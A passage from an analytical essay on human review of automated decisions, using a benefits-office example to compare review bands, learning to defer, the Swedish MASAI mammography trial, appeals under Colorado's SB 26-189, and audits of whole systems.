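Using a single 10% figure for the clerk is still a simplification, because real clerks handle some claims better than others. The reject option ignores this variation and sends a claim to a person when the software is unsure, even if the person would be just as unsure.

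Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed an alternative called learning to defer, in which designers train the system to predict where the person will do better. In both versions, as Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, explain, the system learns to make predictions and to choose which cases to pass on at the same time. For each past case, the designers need the file, the correct answer and the person's decision. Training penalises the system for the software's error on a case it keeps, and for the person's error (plus the cost of asking) on a case it passes on. A well-trained system therefore defers when

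P(person is wrong | case) + cost of asking < P(software is wrong | case)

Suppose two claims both score 0.85. One depends on a fruit picker's payslips, which clerks misjudge only 2% of the time. The other depends on whether the claimant's partner lives with her, which is rarely clear from the file, and clerks get 30% of such claims wrong. Given the unequal weights the office assigns to errors, the expected loss is about 0.33 units if a clerk reviews the fruit picker's claim, about 0.74 if a clerk reviews the other, and 0.60 if the system refuses either one automatically. The system should therefore send only the fruit picker's claim to a clerk.

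That is the efficient answer, but it means software refuses the other woman because people aren't good at judging cases like hers. Anyone who believes the state owes her a human decision will object to this more than to the reject option. The office would probably do better to ask her for more evidence, but it can't if the system only allows it to pay, refuse or pass the file to a clerk.

Learning to defer also needs a lot of data about people. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that the standard methods ask every expert about every training case, even though deferral is meant to save experts' time. With five clerks and 10,000 old claims, the office would need 50,000 readings, or about 8,300 hours. Their own method asks at most one expert about each case, which would reduce this to at most 10,000 readings. In their experiments, it matched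 the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% as many queries. Even so, the system would learn the strengths of the clerks who took part, and some of them will have left by the time the office uses it.

### Which cases to review first

So far we have assumed that the office can pay for every review that is worth its cost. In practice, its clerks can read only a limited number of files. Suppose they can read 4,000 a year and make no mistakes.

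Muric and Minton show that if both kinds of error are equally bad, the clerks should start with the cases scored closest to 0.5. An automatic decision on a case with score p is then wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and this probability is highest at 0.5. A manager who took this as a general rule would start with the office's claims at 0.50, then move to those at 0.20, and then to those at 0.85.

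For the office, this would be a mistake. The expected harm from its automatic decision on a claim with score p is min(p, 4(1 − p)), which peaks at a score of 0.8. A review avoids 0.60 units of harm at a score of 0.85 but only 0.50 units at a score of 0.50, so the office should review the 0.85 group first. Spending all 4,000 reviews there avoids 2,400 units of harm instead of 2,000. The software is more likely to be wrong about a claim at 0.50, but its mistakes there do less harm. A case is "unclear" when the two automatic decisions have similar expected harm, and the odds need not be even.

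*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) gives a more general principle. When two agents share the work and one has limited capacity, that agent should take the cases where its advantage over the other is largest, even if it is better at everything. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how to divide the cases. In the paper's example, a language model that answered 32% of multiple-choice questions correctly was better at college chemistry than one that answered 47% correctly. The same mathematics gives the value of adding capacity. Once the office's clerks have read the claims at 0.85, one more review would save 0.50 units and cost 0.30, so the office should hire.

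A reviewer's advantage also depends on whether she can fix the errors she finds. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was capacity to review 144. The paper compared a queue ordered by the risk of error with one that multiplied risk by the severity of the error and the ease of correcting it. Almost all the answers in both queues were wrong, but the available evidence could correct about 102 errors in the second queue, compared with about 43 in the first.

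No people took part in this test, and Park and colleagues assigned the scores for severity and ease of correction themselves. In the run they break down, the queue with more fixable errors left out every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors are hard to correct. This queue left more harm behind than the risk-based one when they weighted the remaining errors by severity. A benefits office with a similar policy would quickly correct mistyped salaries but leave people with complicated lives at the back of the queue.

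Capacity can also vary from day to day. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, each file sent to a person delays the files behind it, so the system should send fewer as the backlog grows. A claim that a person would decide on a quiet day might be decided automatically when the backlog is long. This is sensible for a help desk, but a benefits office would struggle to justify it to the claimant.

### A trial in breast cancer screening

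Most of this work relies on simulations or old datasets. The best real-world test of giving human attention to the cases that need it is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Two radiologists normally read every breast screening scan there, although very few show cancer and radiologists are in short supply.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the AI version in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored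 8 or more. For the riskiest 1% of scans, the radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

The highest score marks the unclear cases because it doesn't mean that cancer is likely. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of Transpara on 117,709 older Norwegian scans. Radiologists had found cancer in only 5.4% of those that scored 10. Missing a cancer is also far worse than calling back a healthy woman, so the threshold for action is low, and the difficult decisions come at the top of the scale.

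| | AI-supported screening | Normal screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, which add interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. These matter most for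 the view that people should concentrate on unclear cases, because if a single reader had been missing cancers in the scans that scored 1 to 9, more interval cancers should have appeared in the following two years.

Lund University's news release on the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is a little too strong. The rate of missed cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but some of it may reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed anyone, since radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

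MASAI is good evidence that people can halve the attention they give to low-risk cases without losing much. It's weaker evidence for the review band. The radiologists in the AI group had the scores, the marks and the instructions about the top 1% as well as a different division of labour, so no one can tell how much of the improvement came from triage. More importantly, a radiologist still read every scan, whereas the benefits office would pay or refuse 88,000 claims without anyone reading them.

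The saving in time is also smaller than it sounds. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, puts reading time at 30 to 60 seconds per scan. At that speed, the 48,444 readings that the Swedish radiologists avoided would have taken roughly 400 to 800 hours. The saving also depends on how an organisation divides the work. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of many studies by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, found that triage consistently cut radiologists' workload by about half. Replacing one of the two readers with software could instead create more disagreements for other radiologists to settle. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening.

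### Confident errors

The main objection to a review band is that people never see the errors the software makes with confidence. In the benefits office, these include 90 wrongful refusals at a score of 0.97 and 4,400 wrongful payments at scores of 0.02 and 0.20.

Defenders can reply that the office already knows about these errors and has decided that they do too little harm to justify the time needed to find them. Reading the 3,000 claims at 0.97 would take 900 units of clerks' time to prevent 360 units of harm. This is a good reply as long as the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, the office doesn't know how many errors it is accepting, and it is unlikely to find out because its clerks review only the unclear cases.

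Suppose a faulty data feed wrongly shows that some claimants have moved abroad, as happened to the families whose child benefit HMRC stopped. Their claims score 0.97, which raises the number of valid claims at that score from 90 to 500 out of 3,000. The wrongful refusals cost 2,000 units, so these claims belong in the review band. But the clerks still read only the claims at 0.50 and 0.85, where nothing has changed, so the system appears from their records to be working well. A generally overconfident model causes the same problem on a larger scale, because it gives difficult claims extreme scores that keep them out of the band.

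Saketos and colleagues explain why such errors last. Their system learns how far to trust a language model from experts' answers, but it gets those answers only for the questions it passes on. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at some level of confidence, it stops passing on questions at that level and never gets the answers that would correct it. Their solution is to have the system use a low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough expert answers justify a higher one. This protects against trusting the model too early, but their guarantees assume that accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same over time. A data feed that breaks in the third year would also violate that assumption. To notice the problem, an office would need to check a sample of the decisions that nobody otherwise reviews.

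The Norwegian scans give some idea of how common confident errors are in one well-studied system. Larsen and colleagues looked at 200 interval cancers and found that 110 of the earlier scans, or 55%, had scored below 10. A newer version of the software was better at recognising the cancers that radiologists had found, but it did no better on these. It scored 111 of them below 10, including 67 in the low-risk range of 1 to 7.

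Not all of these should count as mistakes that a person could have corrected. Two radiologists had read each of the scans and cleared the woman, and according to the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. A fairer measure is the number of cancers that radiologists found and the software scored as low-risk. There were 32 of these among 737 with the older version and 10 with the newer one. Screening would have missed these cancers if software had cleared every scan that scored 1 to 7, which is about 68% of them. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calls this use of software "rule-out", and it is attractive because more than 99% of scans show no cancer. The radiologists' time saved may justify missing ten cancers in 117,709 scans, but choosing rule-out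 still means accepting that ten women will go home with a cancer that a person would have found.

### Letting software approve but never refuse

One partial remedy is to let the software approve claims by itself but never refuse them. The upper threshold disappears, and every claim the software doesn't pay goes to a clerk. In the EU this would also remove a legal problem with the review band, because the 3,000 automatic refusals at 0.97 involve no human and a high score isn't one of the exceptions in Article 22.

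The office still has to choose where automatic payment stops. If the software pays everything up to 0.8, clerks read the 7,000 proposed refusals, and the policy is the same as having a person decide every serious case. If it pays only up to 0.30, clerks read the 8,000 claims at 0.50 as well. The table compares both versions with the alternatives, and the totals include the cost of reviews:

| Claims that clerks read | Reviews | Total cost, perfect clerks | Total cost, clerks err 10% of the time | Wrongful refusals, clerks err 10% of the time |
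|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11,160 | 11,160 | 690 |
| 0.85 | 4,000 | 9,960 | 10,540 | 150 |
| 0.50 and 0.85 | 12,000 | 8,360 | 10,940 | 550 |
| 0.85 and 0.97 (approve-only up to 0.8) | 7,000 | 10,500 | 11,407 | 69 |
| 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97 (approve-only up to 0.30) | 15,000 | 8,900 | 11,807 | 469 |

With perfect clerks, the approve-only version that stops at 0.30 prevents the last 90 wrongful refusals, but its combined total of clerks' time and harm is 540 units higher than that of the best review band. Finding each of those refusals takes 10 units of clerks' time, while the office counts the harm as 4. An office that still chooses this version is judging either that 4 was too low or that it owes people a human decision for reasons other than accuracy.

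The office may also review high-scoring claims as insurance against errors in the scores. Reading the 3,000 claims at 0.97 is worthwhile only if more than 225 are valid. The scores imply that 90 are, so the office has to believe that the software's error rate at the top of the scale could be two and a half times what it appears to be. After the faulty data feed, the true number was 500. An organisation has good reason to review such claims if its model is new or depends on other agencies' records, and less reason if it has checked its high scores for years.

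Clerks' mistakes complicate this. If clerks are wrong 10% of the time, having them review only the refusals leaves 69 wrongful refusals, the lowest number in the table. Having them also review the claims at 0.50 raises the number to 469, because they then refuse 400 valid claims that the software would have paid. An office mainly concerned about wrongful refusals should therefore set the software to pay claims readily and have clerks review only the refusals.

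Under approve-only automation, the software still confidently pays thousands of invalid claims. A wrongful payment can harm the family that receives it, because the office may demand the money back after they have spent it. In breast screening, an approval would mean telling a woman that her scan is clear. Wrongly clearing her is hard to undo, so a hospital that wanted the same protection would have to reverse the rule and let the software call women back for more tests but never clear them.

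## The case for review at the request of the person affected

A claimant whom the benefits office wrongly refuses is usually the first to know about the mistake. The fruit picker knows that her work is seasonal, and the man with the large deposit knows that it was a loan, but the office's software has neither fact. Supporters of review on request would let the software decide all 100,000 claims and have a clerk review a decision only when the person affected contests it.

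Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) make this case in *How AI can learn from the law*. They compare review on request to appeal courts, which leave most judgments alone and concentrate on disputed ones. A reviewer with fewer cases can also spend longer on each.

Appeals can also uncover errors that a review band misses. The claimants affected by the faulty data feed would know that they hadn't moved abroad, and a manager would find it hard to overlook dozens of letters with the same complaint.

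### From due process to a right to contest

In the United States, the legal argument grew out of disputes over welfare. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, requires a state to offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) asked what happens to that guarantee when software makes the decision. According to the summary in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), she argued that automation upends the traditional safeguards and that agencies need new ones suited to decisions and rules in computer code. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. A hearing could restore one family's benefits while the faulty rule went on affecting others.

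Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, raises two concerns about the right to human intervention. It is unclear whether the right covers only decisions made without human involvement or also those that software effectively shaped. And even someone who clearly has the right may lack the information to use it, or may get a biased reviewer. Almada proposes "contestability by design", in which developers plan for challenges at every stage of a system's life instead of adding a complaints form at the end. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, apply the same principle to government. They want agencies to build in an "off-ramp" so that an agency can stop using a system if people turn out to be unable to challenge it effectively.

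In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for a right to contest AI decisions in the United States and considered how much of the procedure the law should fix in advance. They found limited guidance in Europe, where they described the right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR as "barely articulated". Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) quote this description with approval in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

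Abiri's own argument is about legitimacy, by which he means people's belief that an institution has a right to decide. He cites research showing that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they understand the reasons and have had a say, and he concludes that they need a "credible second look" even when the system is accurate. Legitimacy in this sense is a good reason to offer appeals but a poor way to judge them, because an organisation could make people feel heard without correcting many mistakes.

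### The steps of an appeal

Suppose the software gives the fruit picker's claim a score of 0.85 and refuses it. Before she can ask for a review, she has to learn that the office has refused her, that software played a part, and that she can object. Landau and colleagues would also have the notice explain what she must present to succeed. Without that explanation, she may send the office ten documents but not the one she needs.

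She then needs reasons specific to her claim. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would not let an organisation merely cite its "internal standards or policies". If a score was a main reason for the decision, the organisation would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In one example, a landlord who charges a tenant a larger deposit has to disclose that her risk score was 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

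The draft would also accept the less helpful "credit score and length of employment" as a specific reason. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on a later draft, explains in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that a job applicant who hears that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check. If she learns that the employer counted four months of experience against a requirement of twelve, she can dispute the count or how the employer applied the requirement. Likewise, the fruit picker could find the mistake in a minute if the office told her it had treated her June wages as typical of the whole year.

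Her next step is to send evidence, such as her seasonal contract and a year of payslips. The office has to keep evidence too. Landau and colleagues recommend that an agency be able to reproduce any decision that someone challenges, with the same inputs giving the same output. If the office has updated its software since March without keeping the old version, the reviewer can't find out why the office refused her.

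The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the first decision, since people tend to be reluctant to look for their own mistakes. In this case the software made the decision, so any trained clerk would qualify, provided she does more than run the software again, because the same data would produce the same 0.85. The law firm Ogletree reads Colorado's August draft regulations as reinforcing the reviewer's independence, and MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft would bar reviewers from using automated decision tools in the review.

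A deadline stops the office from avoiding a review by delaying it. According to *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a letter from the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, the August draft follows California's privacy rules. Those rules give an organisation ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 to answer it. Colorado also allows 30 days for the original notice, so a claimant who made her request the day she received the notice could still wait 75 days in all for an answer.

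Whether the decision takes effect during the review may matter more to the fruit picker than the deadline. If someone already receives benefits, the office can keep paying until the review ends. The fruit picker is a new claimant, so the office would have to pay her provisionally and reclaim the money if she lost. Provisional payment protects people with valid claims, but it also gives people without them a reason to appeal. As a compromise, the office could pay provisionally only when the claimant sends a document that addresses the stated reason for refusal. A platform that has suspended an account for suspected fraud has a better argument for leaving the suspension in place during the review, but it should then give the user a much faster answer.

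If the fruit picker wins, the remedy should include the money she missed and a correction to her record, so that the software doesn't refuse her again next spring. Some decisions are harder to undo. A job applicant may win her appeal after the employer has hired someone else.

Finally, the office should look for other people with the same problem. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, by Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), warns that individual grievances may not address systemic harm unless someone aggregates them. At a score of 0.85, the office wrongly refuses 560 seasonal workers. If the clerk who reviews the fruit picker's claim can change only that decision, the other 559 have to appeal for themselves. Letting her report the cause to someone with the authority to reopen similar refusals could help them too.

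### When to look again and when to pay

A reason can be good enough to trigger a review without being good enough to overturn the decision. On the office's figures, the review band ends at 0.925 with a perfect clerk, so a review is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is valid exceeds 7.5%. The office's threshold for refusal is 0.8, so it should pay without further checks only if that chance exceeds 20%.

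At a score of 0.85, 15% of the refused claims are valid, so any appeal deserves a review even if the claimant sends nothing new. At 0.97 only 3% are valid, but the appeal itself is some evidence that the claim is valid. If 10% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and 2% of rightly refused claimants do, about 13% of the appeals at 0.97 would come from people with valid claims, which is enough to justify a review but not a payment.

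How strong the evidence must be to overturn a refusal depends on the score:

strength of evidence needed = odds at the claim's score / odds at the threshold

The odds that a claim scored 0.85 is invalid are 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. At the threshold of 0.8, they are 4 to 1. Starting from the score alone, the office should pay if someone with a valid claim would be more than about 1.4 times as likely to produce the evidence as someone with an invalid one. For a claim scored 0.97, the odds are about 32 to 1, and the evidence would have to be about eight times as likely. A letter insisting that the claimant is entitled to the money probably wouldn't be strong enough, because people with invalid claims can write one too. A seasonal contract might be strong enough if the clerk can confirm it by phoning the farm.

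An appeal panel should use the same threshold as the office's software, unless the office has some reason to weigh the harms differently on appeal. A panel could easily set the wrong standard by requiring claimants to show that their claims are more likely valid than not. The software pays a claim with a 30% chance of being valid, but a panel using that standard would refuse the same claim.

### Why an explanation isn't enough

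Computer scientists have developed many ways to explain a model's output, partly to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues think the standard methods can give someone a reason to challenge a decision but can't justify overturning it.

One popular method is the counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the facts that would have led to a different result. For example, the office might tell the fruit picker that it would have paid her if her June wages had been £20 lower. She could reasonably object that £20 shouldn't make the difference. If she is right that two people with such similar wages should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the decision to pay the person who earned less. Small differences are also sometimes decisive for good reasons, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old.

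Another method, LIME, fits a simple model around one case to estimate which facts raised or lowered the score. It may show that asking for a larger loan made approval more likely, the reverse of what most people would expect. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a conflict means the scoring model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere near the applicant's case. The scoring model could still be right about the applicant herself, and since most models are wrong somewhere, the finding doesn't help her much.

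Counterfactual explanations are better suited to recourse, or advice on getting a better decision next time, than to contesting a decision already made. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. To contest an organisation's decision, the person affected has to find a mistake in it, and they argue that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. Huang and Grote would instead let people test a limited number of hypothetical cases on the model themselves. The fruit picker could then enter different monthly wages and see how the score changed.

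Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is proof that the system used incorrect data. If the office used the payroll record of another woman with the same name, it can enter the right wages and run the software again. If the score then falls from 0.85 to 0.20, the office has to pay or admit that it doesn't trust its own model.

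Disagreement between equally good models can also be grounds for a review. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the office trained 100 such models and 70 refused a claim while 30 paid it. If the data really support refusal, 30 of the models are wrong, and if they support payment, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this claim. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a ground for reversal, but it seems a better reason for a review, because the same figures are compatible with a 70% chance that the refusal was right.

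The most powerful kind is evidence the system never considered, which they call overruling evidence. The fruit picker's contract is an example. The software may have handled her wages correctly and still reached the wrong answer, because it had no information about when the season ends. Incorrect data and disagreements between models show that the office misjudged the facts it had, whereas new evidence bears on whether she is entitled to the money.

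Freiesleben and colleagues support this by proving that taking more evidence into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are as good as the evidence allows. The benefits office treats one kind of error as worse than the other, so its guarantee has to be about total harm rather than the number of errors. Suppose new evidence splits a group of claims scored 0.85 into two equal halves, scored 0.79 and 0.91. The office would now pay the first half, and most of those payments would be mistakes. The share of wrong decisions would rise from 15% to 44%, but the average harm would fall slightly, from 0.60 to about 0.58 units per claim.

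New evidence is harder to act on than a data error. The office has no model that can read a farm contract, so the fruit picker must explain why it matters and a clerk must judge whether she is right. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume both sides want the correct answer, and that many real disputes aren't like that. Some claimants want money they aren't entitled to, and unlimited hypothetical queries would let them work out what income to report. Limiting the number of queries and checking the documents would both help.

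Explanations are still useful. Moreira and colleagues consider them the foundation of any challenge, and the fruit picker's case suggests why. She is unlikely to send her contract, which the clerk needs to change the decision, unless she knows that the office treated her June wages as typical.

### Colorado's right to reconsideration

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will give people a right to review on request. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It replaces a 2024 law that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

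The act settles Almada's question about scope in favour of the broader reading. It applies whenever a system's output affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor, even if a person made the final decision. An organisation therefore can't remove the right by adding a clerk's signature, whereas under Article 22 it could argue that a human had decided.

After an unfavourable decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also understand the system's limitations and main factors, and may not "default to the system output". This definition doesn't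 require the reviewer to be new to the case.

The right to review is heavily qualified, because organisations must offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act's definitions don't cover that phrase. A lender could argue that half an hour of an employee's time is unreasonable for a $200 loan, yet losing such a small sum may hurt the people who apply for it more than a larger loss would hurt others.

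The right to correct data doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. The fruit picker could have the office correct a wage record that belongs to someone else. But if her wage record is accurate and the software has misinterpreted it, she can't demand a new score and has to rely on the human review. She would also have little protection while she waited, because the act's section on review doesn't suspend the decision. Thornhill has asked the state to add safeguards against avoidable harm during the wait.

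Some of the most disputed automated decisions fall outside the act. It excludes content moderation and fraud prevention, and its employment provisions cover only jobs that create an employer-employee relationship. A driver suspended for suspected fraud, as some Uber drivers were, would probably have no right to a review. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires most online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision, and they may not resolve those complaints by automated means alone.

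Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's act, so people can't sue under it. The attorney general's office must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, the day the right takes effect. It published a revised draft on 6 October 2026, and said in the accompanying letter it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise isn't binding. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

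### How many errors appeals reach

Appeals can help only the claimants who make them. If 10% of the 690 claimants whom the office wrongly refused appeal, and 80% of them win, the office corrects about 55 mistakes and leaves 635.

Whether that is a good result depends on the alternative, so the table compares review on request with a clerk who reads every refusal. In both cases, the clerk corrects 80% of the wrongful refusals she sees and never reverses a correct one. Under review on request, 2% of the people the office rightly refused also appeal. The last column gives the harm avoided minus the cost of the reviews.

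| Whose refusals the clerk reviews | Reviews | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful refusals left | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 7,000 | 552 | 138 | 108 |
| Those who appeal, if 10% of the wrongly refused do | 195 | 55 | 635 | 162 |
| Those who appeal, if 50% of the wrongly refused do | 471 | 276 | 414 | 963 |

Even at the lower appeal rate, review on request yields a slightly larger net saving than reading every refusal, because the clerk reads 195 files instead of 7,000. Supporters are attracted by this efficiency, which comes entirely from claimants' knowledge of their own cases. If 11% of the rightly refused also appealed, perhaps because the office paid everyone provisionally, the reviews would cost more than they saved.

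The calculation also counts no harm from a wrong refusal once the office corrects it, although the claimant has gone without money for weeks. If the wait does a quarter of the harm of an uncorrected refusal, the saving at the 10% appeal rate falls from 162 units to 107, about the same as for reading every refusal. The efficient policy also leaves 635 households without money they have a right to, compared with 138. A difference of 54 units will not be very persuasive to anyone who thinks the state owes those households a correct decision.

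Evidence from American health insurance suggests that a 10% appeal rate is realistic, or even optimistic. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed, so fewer than one denial in ten ended in a reversal. Appeals were rarer in plans bought through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, where people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and insurers reversed 44% of the denials appealed, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025). These figures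 include denials made by people as well as by software, so they are evidence of how people use appeals, not of how accurate automated systems are.

People with strong cases may not appeal. Landau and colleagues point out that low-income people find it especially hard to challenge benefit cuts and refusals. Many can't pay a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and the paperwork takes time away from work or caring for relatives. The claimants who most need the benefit may therefore be the least likely to get a mistake corrected.

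This can also hide the cause of the mistakes. Seasonal workers account for at least 560 of the office's 690 wrongful refusals. Suppose only 5% of them appeal, because they are in the fields when the letter arrives, while about 32% of the other 130 do. The overall appeal rate is still 10%, but most of the successful appeals come from the smaller group. A manager who looked for patterns in those appeals could easily conclude that seasonal work was a minor issue.

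The overturn rate of about 82% applies only to Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong may be different, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. Patients may appeal mainly when their doctors think they will win, in which case the other denials are more often correct. An insurer may also reverse a denial that was reasonable on the original file because the doctor has since sent a missing form. But unappealed denials can't all be presumed correct, since some patients will have been too ill or too discouraged to appeal.

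The benefits office has the same difficulty. It received 195 appeals, of which 55 succeeded, an overturn rate of 28%. It would see these figures if 690 of its 7,000 refusals (about 10%) were wrong and 10% of the people wrongly refused appealed, along with 126 people who were correctly refused. It would see the same figures if 2,300 refusals (about 33%) were wrong and only 3% of the people wrongly refused appealed, along with the same 126. Landau and colleagues sensibly advise agencies to treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flawed system, but a low rate doesn't show that the system is sound. To tell whether 10% or 33% of its refusals are wrong, the office would have to check a sample of those that nobody appealed.

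## The case for auditing the system instead of reviewing each case

The benefits office could not tell from its 195 appeals whether 10% or 33% of its refusals were wrong. It could find out by picking 100 refusals at random from those that nobody appealed and investigating them properly. It would find about 9 wrongful refusals if the overall rate were 10%, and about 33 if the rate were 33%.

People who favour audits want organisations to put most of their human effort into auditing the system instead of reviewing each case. A clerk who reads one file after another can correct individual decisions, but she can't easily see what share of all decisions is wrong, or why. Many supporters also doubt that reviewing each case works at all.

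### Green's critique of human oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. It also concludes that the policies cause harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. For example, an office would struggle to defend software that gets one refusal in ten wrong. But if a clerk signs each refusal, the office can say that a person makes the final decision, even though the software is no more accurate.

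When a family wrongly loses its income, the agency and the vendor can also both blame the clerk who signed the decision, even though she didn't choose the software and may have had ten minutes with the file. Green argues that oversight policies let agencies and vendors "shirk accountability" in this way.

His alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

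Green's claim that oversight policies legitimise bad tools is hard to test, because nobody can observe which tools agencies would have abandoned without those policies. Requiring careful review might also discourage agencies from using a bad tool by making it more expensive. Even if he is wrong about legitimacy, his demand for evidence is reasonable, because an office that relies on its clerks to catch mistakes ought to know how many they catch.

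Green's proposal does require people to trust the institution instead of the clerk. Institutionalised distrust, an idea from democratic theory, is one way to earn that trust. Democracies hold elections and let courts review ministers' decisions so that nobody has to assume that officials are competent or honest. Applied to AI, the idea means assuming that both clerks and auditors may lack skill or have bad incentives. An agency would publish evidence of how well they perform, several people would share important decisions, and auditors would rotate so that they don't depend on one client for repeat business. Separate oversight bodies would check each other, and people harmed by poor oversight could go to court. Some of these safeguards conflict. Rotation, for instance, protects auditors' independence but means they leave just as they start to understand the system.

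### Testing oversight before relying on it

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) agrees with Green that oversight often fails but doesn't want to abandon it, because in some settings people have corrected many bad recommendations. While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, he proposed a compulsory test for every high-risk use. In its simplest form, the test compares outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened without it. If the overseers add to the harm or fail to prevent it, the organisation shouldn't rely on them. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials and argued that organisations shouldn't use a system in its current form if human oversight can't prevent its biases. Article 14 of the final Act doesn't require either.

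The benefits office could run the simple version cheaply, because it knows what the software proposed for each claim. Investigators would take 300 proposed refusals that clerks had already reviewed, work out the right answers, and compare them with both the software's proposals and the clerks' decisions. About 30 of the software's refusals would be wrongful, or 120 units of harm. If clerks err 10% of the time, their decisions would also include about 30 errors, but about 3 would be wrongful refusals and 27 wrongful payments, or only 39 units of harm. The clerks' time adds another 90 units, for a total of 129, so on the office's own figures the review is not quite worth it. An office that counted only errors would miss both the reduction in harm and the clerks' time.

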